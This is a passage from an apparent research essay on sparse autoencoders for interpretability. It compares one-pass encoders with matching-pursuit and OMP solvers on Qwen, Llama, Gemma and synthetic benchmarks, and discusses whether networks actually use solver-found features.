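The table shows how well the models predicted text with the reconstruction in place of the original activation vectors. A score of 1 means no loss of accuracy, and 0 means the reconstruction was no better than setting the vectors to zero. Every code used 64 atoms.

| Dictionary | Qwen, encoder | Qwen, OMP | Llama, encoder | Llama, OMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 entries per atom | 0.828 | 0.901 | 0.608 | 0.726 |
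| 30 entries per atom | 0.894 | 0.914 | 0.707 | 0.765 |
| 102 entries per atom | 0.919 | 0.933 | 0.758 | 0.798 |
| 240 full atoms | 0.906 | 0.909 | 0.767 | 0.772 |

A standard SAE with all 16,384 atoms at full size scored 0.983 on Qwen and 0.958 on Llama with its own encoder. The dictionary of 240 full atoms has as many learned values as the Expander SAE with 30 entries per atom. When both used their encoders, the 240-atom dictionary led by 0.060 on Llama. OMP reduced that lead to 0.007, so most of the Expander SAE's disadvantage came from its encoder. The rank argument explains why OMP did so little for the 240-atom dictionary, since a linear encoder can in principle read every coefficient exactly when there are fewer atoms than dimensions.

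OMP is more accurate than the encoder but much slower. On one graphics processor, it handled about 13,000 tokens per second, compared with about 1.8 million for the encoder, so Mendoza-Smith recommends it only for offline analysis. The smallest atoms were also less interpretable. Two language models rated their coherence at 2.83 out of 5, compared with 3.59 for a standard SAE. This may be because the coordinates of the residual stream are largely arbitrary, so there is little reason to expect a feature to occupy just seven of them.

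### Does the network run a solver?

The main objection to powerful solvers is that the network probably doesn't use one, since each neuron in the next layer takes only one inner product with the residual stream. If only an iterative search can find a feature, the network may not be able to detect it either. According to Smith, this is partly why Anthropic's researchers chose SAEs over stronger dictionary learning methods in 2023. Smith considers the concern important, but less serious when the solver uses a dictionary that an SAE has already learned.

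In the three-atom example with $h=(5,0)$, a later neuron that reads the direction $a_2$ receives 4, even though the second feature is absent. If that is enough to activate the neuron, the network behaves as if the feature were present. Matching pursuit therefore gives the better code for explaining what earlier layers wrote into the vector, while the one-pass readout gives the better code for explaining what the later neuron received.

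O'Neill and colleagues reply that limiting researchers to a linear encoder is too strict, because activation vectors result from many rounds of attention and MLP layers. That is a good reason to expect complicated features, but the next layer still has to extract them with little computation. Several layers together could perform a few correction steps, though O'Neill and colleagues don't show that any model does this.

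The clearest evidence for the objection comes from artificial data. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) placed 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, with realistic correlations and hierarchies, and trained SAEs with 4,096 atoms. MP-SAEs had the lowest reconstruction error but were poor at recovering the features. When the features were put into fewer dimensions, the other SAEs explained less of the variance, as expected. MP-SAEs explained more, but their atoms matched the true features less well. They apparently used accidental overlaps between features to reduce the error.

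This seems to contradict the success of MP-SAEs on the 20-concept hierarchy, but the larger test has four times as many features as atoms. A solver therefore has to reconstruct many features that have no atom of their own, and a more flexible solver has more ways to do so with the wrong atoms. Language models probably resemble the larger test more closely.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained linear probes on the 4,096 most common features, using the true labels. The probes had an average F1 of 0.97, while the best SAE reached about 0.88. A single linear readout can therefore detect these features almost perfectly, so SAEs must miss them more because of the dictionary and its training than because of the amortisation gap.

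A small amount of correction may still help. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* (2026) describes an AI agent that raised the best SAE's F1 on this benchmark to 0.97. One of its changes was a LISTA-style encoder that computes a code, finds the residual and uses it to partially correct the code once. With more than three corrections, or separate weights for each, the SAE explained more variance but tracked the true features less well. The author suspects that some of the gains are specific to the benchmark. On language models, the original setting seemed to fail, and the effect of a weaker correction was too small to separate from noise.

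Results from real models are mixed. In *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*, Chanin (2025) trained two MP-SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. They reconstructed activations better than BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs but took longer to train, and Chanin found no evidence that they were better for practical tasks. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports that the MP-SAEs did worse than one-pass SAEs when a few atoms had to identify a concept. It also cites controlled experiments in which FISTA failed to recover the missing features from fixed SAE dictionaries, which again suggests that the dictionary is the bottleneck. But in work it cites by Sun and colleagues on Pythia-160M, searching for codes made targeted probes more selective and generally improved interventions on the model's output.

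The intervention results are the most direct evidence on whether the network uses the features a solver finds. A sharper test would be limited to atoms that the solver activates and the encoder doesn't. Researchers could subtract these atoms' contribution from the activation vector and compare the effect on the model's predictions with the effect of subtracting random vectors of equal magnitude.
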